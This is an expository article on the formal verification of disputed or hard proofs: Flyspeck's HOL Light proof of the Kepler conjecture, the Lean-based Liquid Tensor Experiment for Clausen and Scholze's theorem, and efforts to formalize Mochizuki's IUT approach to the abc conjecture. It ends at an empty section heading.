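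Ordinary interval arithmetic cannot prove that *x*(1 − *x*) is at most 0.25, however many boxes it uses, because the bound for the box containing ½ always comes out slightly too high. A few of the Flyspeck inequalities are sharp in the same way, with the two sides equal at a corner of the box. The example has this form if *x* is restricted to the interval from 0 to ½. The slope, 1 − 2*x*, is never negative there, so the function is largest at *x* = ½, where exact arithmetic gives ¼. Solovyev's software used the same argument close to the corner and ordinary interval arithmetic everywhere else.

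The job was slow because HOL Light does not use the processor's built-in arithmetic, so its kernel has to derive every sum and product as a theorem. Hales spent months reworking the inequalities until an ordinary program could prove them all in about 10 hours. In HOL Light the same job took about 5,000 processor hours, even after Solovyev had stored large addition and multiplication tables as theorems and used an unverified program to work out in advance where to cut each box. The computation ran on 32 processor cores in Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014 and took less than a week.

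### What the project cost

Hales puts the human effort at about 20 person-years, or some 40,000 hours. This matches his forecast of 2006, but both numbers are estimates, and he made the forecast before Marchal's cells changed the proof. The formal proof runs to about half a million lines. Mark Adams, who managed the Hanoi group, told other users of HOL Light that it expands into billions of elementary inferences. The computing time looks like this:

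| Part | Proof assistant | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Text | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs (18,762) | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs (43,078) | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities (in some 23,000 pieces) | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor hours |

A laptop can handle everything except the inequalities in the last row. Hales thinks better algorithms could make those feasible on a laptop too, since the software still relies on methods from the 1990s and repeats some calculations needlessly.

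### Errors in the published proof

While preparing the blueprint, Hales found a gap in the argument published in 2006. It assumes at one point that every region of the network around a ball is bounded by a simple polygon. This fails, for instance, when a triangle of neighbours sits inside a larger region without touching its edge. The proof handles such cases by sliding the triangle rigidly across the sphere until it is close enough to another ball for a new line to join them. Hales and Ferguson had not considered that a different ball, hidden from the triangle behind one of the network's lines, might block the triangle first.

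Hales and colleagues showed in the 2009 revision that this never happens. The repair takes about a dozen pages and several new computer calculations. The official account calls the gap the most significant error the project found.

The same revision lists about three pages of smaller corrections. Most are misprints, such as 0.2274 for 0.02274, but some are mathematical. The proof of one lemma relied on a bound that does not follow from the theorem it cites, so Hales and his colleagues had to prove the lemma another way, again with new calculations. The published version had also lost the definition of two constants. During the formalization itself, the team corrected "hundreds of small errors".

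The team was able to repair all of these mistakes, and the 1998 strategy held up, so the referees' confidence in the approach was justified. But the published proof did not meet the usual journal standard that each step be correct as printed.

### What stayed on trust

Hales calls his hand translation of the theorem about tame graphs from one proof assistant, Isabelle, into another, HOL Light, "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". HOL Light cannot import the theorem from Isabelle, and its kernel does not allow the shortcut through ML that the Isabelle proof relies on. Hales therefore translated the theorem and all the definitions behind it, and the HOL Light proof takes the translated statement as an assumption. If he had copied a definition wrongly, both proofs would still pass their own system's checks, but the assumption in HOL Light might not match the theorem proved in Isabelle.

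There are good reasons to think that the parts of the proof done in the two systems fit together. The translation between them is rote and involves no mathematical reasoning, and both systems generated their list of graphs from the same master file. Their logics are also very similar. The theorem concerns only graphs with at most fifteen nodes, so in principle it could be written as an enormous problem in true-or-false variables, which would have the same answer in either system.

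Before the translated theorem could be used, Hales also had to prove in HOL Light that two definitions of "planar" agree. In Isabelle, a graph is planar if a certain drawing procedure can produce it. That procedure came from a program Hales wrote around 1993, without formalization in mind. In HOL Light, planarity is defined by an equation for hypermaps. Hales remembers the proof as "a very unpleasant experience". Unlike the translation, it is a formal proof, so nobody has to take it on trust.

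The way the team assembled the inequalities poses a smaller risk. HOL Light cannot pass a theorem from one session to another, and the 23,000 pieces came from many sessions running in parallel. The team built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it matches one saved by the session that proved it. They used this version only to join the pieces, but an auditor has to examine it. Adams, who audited the formal proof, argued that an auditor should assume malicious intent and not rely on honest mistakes being unlikely.

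Adams exported the main theorem as a record of its elementary steps and replayed it in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. That version of the theorem assumes the results of all three calculations, so the replay checked only the text part of the proof. Josef Urban, a computer scientist then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and an anonymous referee each checked all parts of the proof. Repeating the verification of the inequalities at Radboud in October 2014 took about 9,370 processor hours and gave identical results. These reruns make a hardware fault or a careless announcement very unlikely. They are little evidence that the hand translation is correct, since a rerun repeats any error in the files.

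Removing the join between the Isabelle and HOL Light parts of the proof would mean proving the graph theorem inside HOL Light. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist who had advised Hales to use HOL Light, wrote a program to translate the Isabelle definitions automatically, and Harrison turned its output into HOL Light definitions. Solovyev's experiments suggested that the enumeration would take about 3,000 hours in HOL Light. When Hales described this work in 2022, nobody had yet compared Harrison's translation with Hales's own. By June 2026, nobody had rebuilt the proof in Lean either, and the benchmark page for the problem still listed it as unsolved. According to that page, Mathlib had no definition of packing density and none of the certified interval arithmetic that Flyspeck relied on.

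## The Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020 to 2022

Peter Scholze, a number theorist at the University of Bonn and a Fields medallist, asked for a formalization because he did not fully trust one of his own proofs, whereas Hales had started Flyspeck because referees would not certify a proof he believed. On 5 December 2020, Scholze posted a challenge on Buzzard's blog for users of proof assistants to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen, of the University of Copenhagen, had announced. Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led a group of about fifteen people who formalized it in Lean over the next nineteen months. They named the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment after the "liquid" vector spaces in the theorem and Liquid Tension Experiment, a progressive rock band that Scholze and Commelin both like.

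### Why Scholze doubted his proof

Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* describes how Scholze found the proof during one week in July 2019, working almost entirely in his head. By Thursday afternoon he was missing one piece. He was hungover on Friday but finished the proof anyway, because he had no time that weekend and doubted he could rebuild the whole argument in his head on Monday. He wrote it down four months later. The proof had so many interacting parts that he knew he might have missed something. Clausen told *Nature* that it "looked convincing, but it was simply too novel".

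The challenge gave ten reasons for wanting a formalization, which Commelin (2023) goes through one by one in *Liquid Tensor Experiment: A case study in epistemology of proof*. Groups around the world were studying the new theory, but as far as Scholze knew, none had dared to look at the details of this proof. Other mathematicians would cite the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

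Scholze also worried that he could convince people of a wrong proof. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution. Later, his proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, convinced several top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake. He wrote that "being 99.9% sure is not enough" for a theorem this fundamental, a stricter standard than the 99% certainty the Kepler referees had reported.

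Scholze did not expect a journal to remove the doubt. In his chapter of *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), Buzzard recalls Scholze suggesting that ordinary refereeing would perhaps not go deeply into this part of the work. A referee would have needed broad expertise. According to *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023), the proof combines category theory, homological algebra, analysis and topology, and one key step also uses combinatorics and convex geometry. Scholze said he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof, and he assumed that readers would have the same trouble.

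Buzzard passed the request on to Commelin, who had used Lean for several years and knew the new theory. Commelin thought the job could take a year or more, and he worried that he would finish after two years and hear other mathematicians say, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it". Before starting, he therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze wrote the December post in reply.

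### What the theorem says

Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the standard way of describing which points of a set lie close together, because topological spaces fit badly with algebra. In algebra, two groups are equivalent if a map between them matches their elements one to one. This is no longer true when the groups are also topological spaces. For example, the real numbers can have their usual closeness, or every number can be isolated from all the others. The map that sends each number to itself, from the isolated version to the usual one, is continuous and matches the numbers one to one, but the two versions are not equivalent. The standard tools of algebra therefore fail.

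Their substitute is the condensed set, which is defined by the maps into it from profinite sets. A profinite set is the result of an endless series of finite choices, each refining the one before. In a decimal expansion, for example, the first digit after the point places a number between 0 and 1 in one of ten intervals, the second places it in one of a hundred smaller intervals, and so on. The infinite strings of digits form a profinite set, in which all points are separate. Gluing together the strings that stand for the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, produces the unbroken interval from 0 to 1.

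The theorem concerns condensed abelian groups, which are condensed sets whose elements one can add and subtract:

if 0 < *p*′ < *p* ≤ 1, *S* is a profinite set and *V* is a *p*-Banach space, then Extⁱ(*M*(*S*), *V*) = 0 for every *i* ≥ 1

Here *M*(*S*) is the space of *p*′-measures on *S*. A measure assigns weight, positive or negative, to parts of a set. On a finite set, it gives each point a number, and its *p*′-size is the sum of the numbers' absolute values, each raised to the power *p*′. On a profinite set, it gives a number to every box at every stage. The numbers in the small boxes must add up to the number in the larger box that contains them, and a single bound on the size must hold at all stages. This bound excludes weight that is spread too thinly. If *p*′ is ½, a weight of 1 shared equally among 100 boxes has size 100 × √0.01 = 10, and among 10,000 boxes it has size 100, so the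 size grows without bound as the boxes shrink. Clausen and Scholze had first hoped to allow all measures, but Commelin (2023) explains in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* that a counterexample built from the entropy function *x* log |*x*| rules that out.

A *p*-Banach space is a vector space without gaps, in which every vector has a length and multiplying a vector by a number λ multiplies its length by |λ|*ᵖ*. For example, if *p* is ½, the length of a point (*x*, *y*) in the plane can be √|*x*| + √|*y*|. The points of length at most 1 form a four-pointed star with sides that curve inwards. The star contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, which has length about 1.41. Sets like this are not convex, and much of classical analysis depends on convexity.

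The group Ext¹(*A*, *B*) lists the ways to combine *A* and *B* into a larger object that contains *B* and leaves *A* when one divides *B* out. One can always put *A* and *B* side by side, but sometimes there are other ways. Suppose *A* and *B* are both the group with two elements. On a clock with four hours, 0 to 3, the hours 0 and 2 form a copy of *B*. If one ignores the difference between hours that are two apart, only "even" and "odd" remain, and they form a copy of *A*. The four-hour clock is not the side-by-side combination, so here Ext¹ has two elements. The higher Ext groups describe longer chains of the same kind. According to the theorem, *p*′-measures and *p*-Banach spaces combine only side by side.

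Clausen and Scholze need this to treat analysis as algebra. They want to integrate any function from *S* to *V* against every measure on *S* in exactly one way, and this is compatible with the rest of the algebra only if the Ext groups vanish. Commelin and Topaz call the theorem the technical core of the claim that the real numbers, together with the liquid vector spaces, form an "analytic ring", a number system with a workable notion of completeness. Clausen and Scholze already had such a notion for the *p*-adic numbers, the number systems built from a prime *p*.

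Without the theorem, the *p*-adic part of the theory would have survived, but the theory would not have covered the real numbers unless somebody found another notion of completeness for them. New algebraic proofs of classical results in complex geometry would have lost their basis, although the results have older proofs. Scholze's larger claim, that condensed sets should replace topological spaces in the foundations of mathematics, would have been untenable.

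### Theorem 9.4 and the order of its constants

Scholze told Commelin that he was unsure of one technical ingredient, Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes. On the project's home page, the Lean community calls it the "sub-boss", a video game term for a lesser opponent faced before the final one.

For the measures in Theorem 9.4, Scholze replaces each real value by a series in a variable *T* with whole-number coefficients, and setting *T* = ½ recovers the real value. This amounts to binary notation in which any whole number, positive or negative, can be a digit. Three quarters is *T* + *T*², but it is also 3*T*² and 1 − *T*². Two series represent the same number exactly when they differ by a multiple of 2*T* − 1. A bound on the size of a series leaves finitely many choices for each digit, so the bounded series form profinite sets, which condensed mathematics handles well.

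Theorem 9.4 then concerns a chain of spaces of functions with values in *V*. The first space contains functions *f* of one measure, the next contains functions of two measures, and so on. The first map in the chain turns *f* into *f*(*a* + *b*) − *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*), which is zero when *f* respects addition. If *f* is defined only for measures of size at most *c*, the formula makes sense only when *a* + *b* also has size at most *c*. Restricting *a* and *b* to size at most *c*/2 guarantees this. Every later map in the chain needs a similar restriction.

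A chain is exact if everything that the next map sends to zero comes from the space before. Theorem 9.4 is a version of exactness with bounds. The Lean file calls the formal statement "first_target", and in ordinary notation it reads:

for every *m* there are constants *k* ≥ 1, *K* and *c*₀ such that, for every finite set *S* and every *V*, the chain is exact up to its *m*-th place with constants *k*, *K* and *c*₀

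The chain is exact with these constants if the following holds for every *c* ≥ *c*₀ and every function *h* in the chain defined for sizes up to *kc*. Some function in the previous space has an image close to the restriction of *h* to sizes up to *c*. The distance between that image and the restricted *h* is at most *K* times the size of the image of *h* under the next map, plus an arbitrarily small error. The constant *k* determines how much of the domain is lost, and *K* limits how far sizes can grow.

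Theorem 9.4 is difficult because "there are constants" comes before "for every finite set *S*", so the same three constants must work for every *S*, however large. A much simpler problem shows why this is hard. Suppose *n* numbers that add up to zero are written around a circle, and we want *n* other numbers whose successive differences are the given ones. Such numbers always exist. But if the first half of the given numbers are all 1 and the second half all −1, the numbers we want climb by *n*/2 and come down again, so one of them must be at least *n*/4 in absolute value. For each *n* there is a constant that limits the solution, but no constant works for every *n*. The bound in Theorem 9.4 carries over from finite sets to profinite sets, which are limits of finite ones, only if the constants do not depend on *S*.

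The constants may depend on *m*, and Scholze's proof goes by induction on *m*. Adding two measures can double the size, so nearly every step weakens the bounds, and he had to choose a hierarchy of constants in the right order. The companion statement used for the induction, Theorem 9.5, alternates "for every" and "there is" six times. Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

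### How the group divided the work

Commelin spent the first month writing the statement of Theorem 9.4 in Lean, then opened the project to anyone. The contributors wrote a blueprint using Patrick Massot's software, which links each lemma in the text to its Lean counterpart and draws a graph of which lemmas depend on which. Mathematicians with no training in Lean could read the blueprint, and everyone could see where work remained.

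Commelin posted separate pieces of the proof on the Lean users' chat forum, and people picked the ones that suited them. In May 2021 Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, saw a request for Gordan's lemma, a result close to his own work in combinatorial geometry, and spent a week formalizing it. Scholze answered questions on the forum throughout.

The group also wrote statements long before it could prove them. Commelin and Topaz give the example of the claim that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, a setting in which the usual algebra of exact sequences works. Once somebody had entered the claim in Lean with "sorry" in place of the proof, everyone could use exact sequences of condensed abelian groups while other contributors split the missing proof into smaller claims and filled them in. Because no construction existed yet, people could rely only on the properties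 that the group had written down, which later made definitions easier to change. When the group had to extend its definition of Ext from single objects to chains of objects, Lean flagged every proof that depended on the old construction, and the other proofs still worked.

Commelin entered the last line of the proof of Theorem 9.4 at 1:10 a.m. on 29 May 2021, less than six months after Scholze's post. The step from there to the theorem about Ext groups took more than twice as long, because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary algebra. According to the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update, Scott Morrison defined Ext and a related construction for Mathlib, and Adam Topaz proved that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category. Riccardo Brasca and Topaz formalized the snake lemma, a standard tool for exact sequences, and Filippo Nuccio worked on the passage from series to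 real measures. The group finished on 14 July 2022, when Topaz labeled the last code change "DONE" during a workshop at a US mathematics institute.

Commelin had tried to understand the proof on paper, but his attempts "all failed dramatically", he reports in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, the slides of a talk about the project. As in Flyspeck, contributors could each prove a lemma without understanding the whole proof. Commelin adds that Lean keeps track of every lemma's side conditions, which a reader of the paper proof has to keep in mind.

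Many people can thus check a proof that none of them could hold in mind as a whole. But the pieces came from Scholze's manuscript, and he was there to explain any that were unclear. Flyspeck also had its author, who designed the blueprint. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a group could formalize a proof of this difficulty without its author, or against the author's wishes. It does show that someone can lead such a project without understanding the proof at first, and learn it along the way. Scholze said in June 2021 that, besides himself and Clausen, the computer and Commelin understood the proof.

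### What the check found

The group found no fatal error. Scholze judged the written proof correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions", but two of these worried him.

One problem concerned quotient norms. A quotient treats many vectors as a single element, whose size is the greatest lower bound of the vectors' sizes, and sometimes none of the vectors is that small. Scholze admitted to sweating a little for a day before a very minor change to the argument solved the problem. The other was a wrong hypothesis in Lemma 9.6, which he also corrected quickly. Both were the kind of oversight that had made him ask for a formalization. The proof "walks a fine line", he wrote, and if some step had needed constants quite different from those he had claimed, the whole argument might have collapsed.

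The formalizers also replaced the Breen–Deligne resolution, which Scholze's proof used, with something simpler. The resolution represents any abelian group by a chain of simpler groups, and proving that it exists requires results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin wrote down the properties that the proof used and found that a less demanding construction called *Q*′, which goes back to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, has them too. *Q*′ is not a resolution, but if all the Ext groups from *Q*′(*A*) to *B* vanish, then so do all those from *A* to *B*. The Lean community wrote that, to its knowledge, this lemma had not appeared in the literature. Its *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* describes the substitute as "much easier to state and prove". The project also answered a question that Scholze had left open in his notes.

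Scholze learned from the formalization why his proof works. When he issued the challenge, he did not understand why he had to leave the real numbers for series with whole-number coefficients. He found the reason while the group was formalizing Gordan's lemma, which is about the grid points in a cone. For example, every grid point in the wedge of the plane between the directions (1, 0) and (1, 2) is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The lemma is that every cone with rational edges has such a finite list. The proof needed a good deal of this kind of convex geometry, and Scholze realized that its key step turns a nonconvex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

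With *p*′ = ½ again, the number ¼ has size √¼ = ½, and so does its stand-in *T*². The series 2*T*² has size 1, twice the size of *T*², but the number it stands for, ½, has size only about 0.71. The size of a series grows in proportion to its digits, as ordinary length does, so the inward-curving star disappears. The digits must be whole numbers, however, and Gordan's lemma deals with that restriction.

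This discovery qualifies the common complaint that formalization confirms a theorem without explaining it. Scholze found the explanation because the group made every ingredient explicit, but the Lean code itself does not provide it. Commelin told *Nature* that anyone who looked only at the code would find the proof very hard to understand, and Scholze said he could not yet see how proof assistants would help his creative work. By January 2023 Commelin and Reid Barton were looking for a proof that people could check without a computer. They hoped to write the ordinary algebraic argument and have a general rule supply all the bounds. The rule worked for the snake lemma and other standard tools, but failed at one estimate in the main proof.

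### Matching the statement to the theorem

The formal version of the main theorem is three lines of Lean, and a mathematician who knows the subject can recognize the printed theorem in it. But those lines depend on more than 1,000 definitions, including those of the real numbers, profinite sets, condensed abelian groups and Ext. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) recounts that Commelin warned of the danger of a trivial proof at a symposium in 2022. If a malicious contributor had defined Ext as always zero, for example, the theorem would have been trivially true.

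Since nobody was going to read all the definitions, Commelin and his colleagues wrote five short files of examples, one for each of the main objects in the theorem, to show that the objects behave as mathematicians expect. One file proves that Ext¹(*A*, *A*) is a copy of *A* when *A* is the group of hours on an *n*-hour clock. For *n* = 2 this is the example of the four-hour clock, and the proof would fail if the definition of Ext always gave zero. Another file proves that multiplying a vector in a *p*-Banach space by λ multiplies its length by |λ|*ᵖ*. Commelin compares the method to the duck test.

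Such tests catch crude mistakes, but a subtle one could pass all five files. Scholze found it unfeasible to check the definitions. He thought a person could more easily see that a proof contains enough ideas to work than be certain that every definition in its statement is right. Gonthier had recommended the reverse for the four colour theorem, with a person reading the statement and the computer checking the proof. Scholze was confident because he had watched the formalizers follow his manuscript line by line. This is also good evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong one would probably have broken some step that worked on paper. Later readers, who did not watch, have mainly the example files to go on.

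### Size and cost

The project's size is recorded fairly exactly. Commelin (2022), in *blogpost*, a discussion thread about the announcement, names eighteen people who formalized parts of the proof and six who gave technical help. Ben Toner, one of the six, posted counts of the code in the same thread. Brasca (2022), in *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, adds figures from September 2022.

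| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Theorem 9.4 | 5 December 2020 to 29 May 2021, just under 6 months |
| From Theorem 9.4 to the full theorem | to 14 July 2022, a further 13½ months |
| Lines of Lean | 90,967, or 72,661 without blank lines and comments |
| Recorded changes to the code | 6,185 |
| Definitions, theorems and other items behind the result | 24,780, of which 5,525 were new |
| Hours worked | not recorded |

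Neither Commelin nor Brasca gives the total hours worked. Fifteen people working full time for nineteen months would have put in about 24 person-years, but the real figure must be much lower, since many contributors took on single pieces, as Mehta did with his week on Gordan's lemma. The German Research Foundation funded a research position for Commelin to work on the project. The other costs were comparatively small because the proof contains no large calculations like those in Flyspeck.

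Mathlib and Lean's core library supplied more than three quarters of the items the theorem depends on. Even so, over 32,000 of the project's own lines were general background that belongs in Mathlib. The group first tried to move this material into the library while working on the proof, but could not keep up. Mathlib changes constantly, and code written for an old version stops working with a new one. Brasca reports that after six months without an update, moving the project to the current version was very difficult.

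### Whether anyone needed the check

The reaction Commelin feared has some merit. The theorem turned out to be true, and the proof needed only small repairs. Many mathematicians would have accepted it on Scholze's word, as most of them accepted the Kepler proof before Flyspeck, and doing so would have caused no harm.

But that belief would have rested on Scholze's reputation, and he had explained why this was poor evidence. Top mathematicians had once accepted his false proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, and by his account nobody but the authors had gone through the details of the liquid theorem. Eighteen months after he wrote the proof down, it still contained the kind of mistake he suspected, in the part he suspected, although the two slips that worried him do not show that the proof was close to failing.

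It is harder to say how much doubt the project removed. The "99.9% sure" in Scholze's challenge is better read as a standard for foundational theorems than as an estimate of his own certainty. Read literally, it leaves one chance in a thousand of an error, and almost nobody would spend years on that. Scholze later said that watching the formalization of Theorem 9.4 "radically changed" his confidence in the argument, which suggests a gain of more than a tenth of a percentage point.

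The sceptics have a stronger case against the second half of the project. Scholze had no remaining doubts about the main proof once Lean accepted Theorem 9.4 in May 2021, and the group could have stopped then if its only aim had been to settle those doubts. He said afterwards that the second half was an impressive achievement but had added nothing to his confidence. More than two thirds of the project's nineteen months therefore went into steps he already regarded as safe. That work gave Lean's users a large body of formal algebra and the formal theorem itself, and it showed that a proof assistant could handle current research in a very abstract field.

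Scholze's doubts were unusually easy to address because he could name the theorem that worried him and wanted to know if it was wrong. Scholze, who is also a leading critic of the claimed proof of the abc conjecture, spent months helping strangers look for mistakes in his proof.

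## The abc conjecture: formalizing a proof that experts dispute

Scholze asked others to check his theorem because he was unsure of it, but Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, is sure of his proof of the abc conjecture. Scholze is the best-known of the mathematicians who think Mochizuki's proof fails, and the two have disagreed about a single step since 2018. A group that includes two members of the Liquid Tensor Experiment is now trying to examine that step with Lean, but so far has neither a formal proof nor a refutation.

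### The conjecture and Mochizuki's strategy

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common prime factor. Multiplying together the primes that divide any of the three, each taken once, gives the radical, rad(*abc*). The radical is usually much larger than *c*. For 5 + 16 = 21 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210. But 3 + 125 = 128 is 3 + 5³ = 2⁷, and its radical is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985 that such cases are rare:

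for every ε > 0, only finitely many of these triples satisfy *c* > rad(*abc*)^(1+ε)

The conjecture would be false without the ε, since 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81, 1 + 728 = 729 and so on through the powers of 9 all have *c* larger than the radical. Number theorists care about the conjecture because it implies many other results. If *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, for example, the radical is at most *abc*, which is less than *c*³, so *cⁿ* exceeds the radical raised to the power *n*/3. The abc conjecture therefore implies that Fermat's Last Theorem has at most finitely many counterexamples with *n* ≥ 4.

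Mochizuki approaches the conjecture through elliptic curves. The triple 3 + 125 = 128 gives the curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − 3)(*x* + 125). At each odd prime that divides one of the three numbers, the curve has a "*q*-parameter", which reflects how often the prime occurs. For example, 5 occurs three times in 125, and the *q*-parameter at 5 is divisible by 5 exactly six times. Adding up these contributions gives a number *h*, which is large when the triple contains high powers. Proving the conjecture requires a bound on *h* that depends on which primes occur but not on how often.

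Project LANA (2026), the group trying to formalize the proof, outlines Mochizuki's plan for such a bound in its interim report. The plan is to show that *N*·*h* ≤ *h* + *C* for some *N* of at least 2 and some fairly small *C*, which would mean that *h* is at most *C*/(*N* − 1). With *N* = 11 and *C* = 50, for instance, *h* could not exceed 5. A known argument gives the inequality for a few special curves that have a partner whose *q*-parameters are powers of the original curve's, but almost all curves have no such partner.

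Mochizuki's substitute is a second copy of ordinary arithmetic, which he joins to the first by matching the *N*th power of *q* in one copy with *q* itself in the other. Raising to a power respects multiplication but not addition. For example, 2² × 3² = 6², but 2² + 3² is 13, not 5². The two copies therefore share multiplication and certain symmetry groups, but not addition. Some facts can still be transferred between them. The numbers of the form 4*x* + 6*y*, with *x* and *y* integers, are defined by addition, but they are also the multiples of 2, the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6, which can be found by multiplication alone. Mochizuki wants to transfer the size of *q* in a similar way, up to a small error.

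He does this in the third of his four papers. Theorem 3.11 describes an algorithm that uses only the shared data and produces a range of possible regions for the "Θ-pilot", the object that stands for the powers of *q*. The range reflects three kinds of ambiguity, which he calls indeterminacies. Corollary 3.12 compares these regions with the "*q*-pilot", which stands for *q* itself:

−|log(*q*)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|

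In simplified terms, the left side is −*h*, the logarithmic volume of the *q*-pilot. The right side is an upper bound on the volume of the regions, and a later calculation is meant to show that it is about −*N*·*h* + *C*. Rearranging gives *N*·*h* ≤ *h* + *C*.

### What Scholze and Stix objected to

Mochizuki released the papers in August 2012 under the name inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. They are long, use many new terms, and depend on his earlier work. Colleagues at RIMS studied them and ran workshops, and some were convinced. Many outside experts could not tell which steps they needed to check.

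In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in the same area of geometry as Mochizuki, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then released a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, in which they argued that the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 has a serious flaw. They wrote that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

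Their argument is about scale. The link between the two copies matches the Θ-pilot with the *q*-pilot, although one is *N* times as large as the other. Here *N* is the average of the squares 1², 2², 3² and so on up to ((*l* − 1)/2)², where *l* is a prime that Mochizuki chooses. *N* is 11 when *l* = 11, and about *l*²/12 when *l* is large. Scholze and Stix drew a hexagon of maps between copies of the real numbers, with the link along the top, and found that the two routes around it differ by a factor of *N*. Using the same real numbers throughout requires cancelling this factor by rescaling, which reduces the inequality to roughly *h* ≤ *h* + *C*. That is true for every *h*, so it gives no bound on *h*.

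Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory keeps apart. He agrees that the diagram fails if one works inside a single system of arithmetic, and says this is why he uses two. In Mochizuki (2025), *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, he complains that they never stated or proved any logical relationship between their simplified version and the original. They wrote only that they were confident restoring the details would not change their conclusion. He compares this to disproving *x*² · *y*² = *z*² and announcing that the Pythagorean theorem is false. He says they have also ignored or declined his offers of further discussion.

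Mochizuki's complaint is partly justified. To show that his strategy cannot work, Scholze and Stix do have to show that their simplified version captures it. But they also reported that nobody in Kyoto could give them a convincing argument for the step, and that objection doesn't depend on the simplified version. Critics don't have to show that a missing step is impossible, because whoever claims a proof has to supply its steps.

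*Publications of the RIMS*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though he reportedly took no part in the decision. He marked the publication with a 65-page answer to his critics. According to *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a post on Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog, Mochizuki never names Scholze or Stix in the answer and calls them the "redundant copies school". The dispute continued after publication, and in 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that demonstrates an essential defect in the theory.

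Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona rejects both positions. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he calls Mochizuki's proof incomplete and presents his own papers as a robust version of the theory. He also calls every assertion of Scholze and Stix on the matter "mathematically false". By November 2025, in *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (2025), he was presenting his papers and Mochizuki's together as a proof of abc. Mochizuki dismisses Joshi's version as a fabrication with no logical connection to IUT, the same charge he makes against Scholze and Stix. No formalization of Joshi's version appears to exist.

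### How Lean came into the dispute

The first plan to formalize IUT came from outside Mochizuki's circle. In autumn 2023 Fumiharu Kato, then a professor at Tokyo Institute of Technology, heard Commelin lecture on the Liquid Tensor Experiment and wondered whether the same method could settle the argument over abc. He recruited Commelin and Topaz, followed by the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya and, in December 2024, Hoshi. They named the project LANA, for "Lean for anabelian geometry". Anabelian geometry, Mochizuki's field, studies how much of a geometric object one can recover from its symmetry groups.

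Mochizuki became interested in formalization in July 2025, when he followed a Tokyo workshop on it online and then emailed Topaz. That October he published a report that responds to a critical article by the writer James Douglas Boyd and ends with a long case for Lean. He calls Lean the best and perhaps the only technology for "liberating mathematical truth from the yoke of social/political dynamics". Lean's checking doesn't depend on a senior researcher's taste or on how an argument looks to an outsider. He thought meaningful results would take at least several more years, because nobody had both a thorough understanding of IUT and professional skill in Lean. To show the difficulty, he noted that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was still unfinished. An Anthropic model completed that formalization eleven months later, as Buzzard reported in *FLT* (2026).

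ZEN University, an online university in Japan, announced LANA on 31 March 2026, with Utrecht University and the University of Alberta as partners. According to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026), the project has five core members and about seven junior ones. It aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to verify IUT, and it promises neutrality. Its members have ties to both sides. Hoshi took part in the 2018 discussions as Mochizuki's colleague and is a partner in Mochizuki's own formalization work, while Commelin and Topaz previously helped formalize Scholze's theorem. Kawakami, who offered the prize, helps fund the project.

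In April 2026 Mochizuki set out his own plan. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, divides the work into five stages:

| Stage | What to formalize |
|---|---|
| 1 | The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 |
| 2 | Theorem 3.11, assuming the first two papers |
| 3 | The first two papers, assuming his earlier work |
| 4 | The earlier work, from 1995 to 2015 |
| 5 | The numerical estimates that lead to abc |

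He begins with the disputed step because it has received the most attention, and he thinks it is not so difficult. He expects that only his own group can write the outline code for the first two stages, but that others, perhaps with AI, could do most of the rest. His main purpose is to record the theory's logic precisely, so that readers cannot misinterpret it. Verification matters less to him because he considers that logic simple.

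His group had by then written "skeletal" Lean code for part of the first stage. An intermediate result, which he calls Theorem 3.11.5 and which appears nowhere in the published papers, splits the disputed step in two. The code covers only the passage from Theorem 3.11.5 to Corollary 3.12, and the group was still working on the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Theorem 3.11.5. Skeletal code relies on black boxes, statements that Lean takes as given until somebody proves them. When Lean accepts the code, the conclusion follows from the black boxes, but one of them could contain the disputed claim.

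### The step that LANA could not prove

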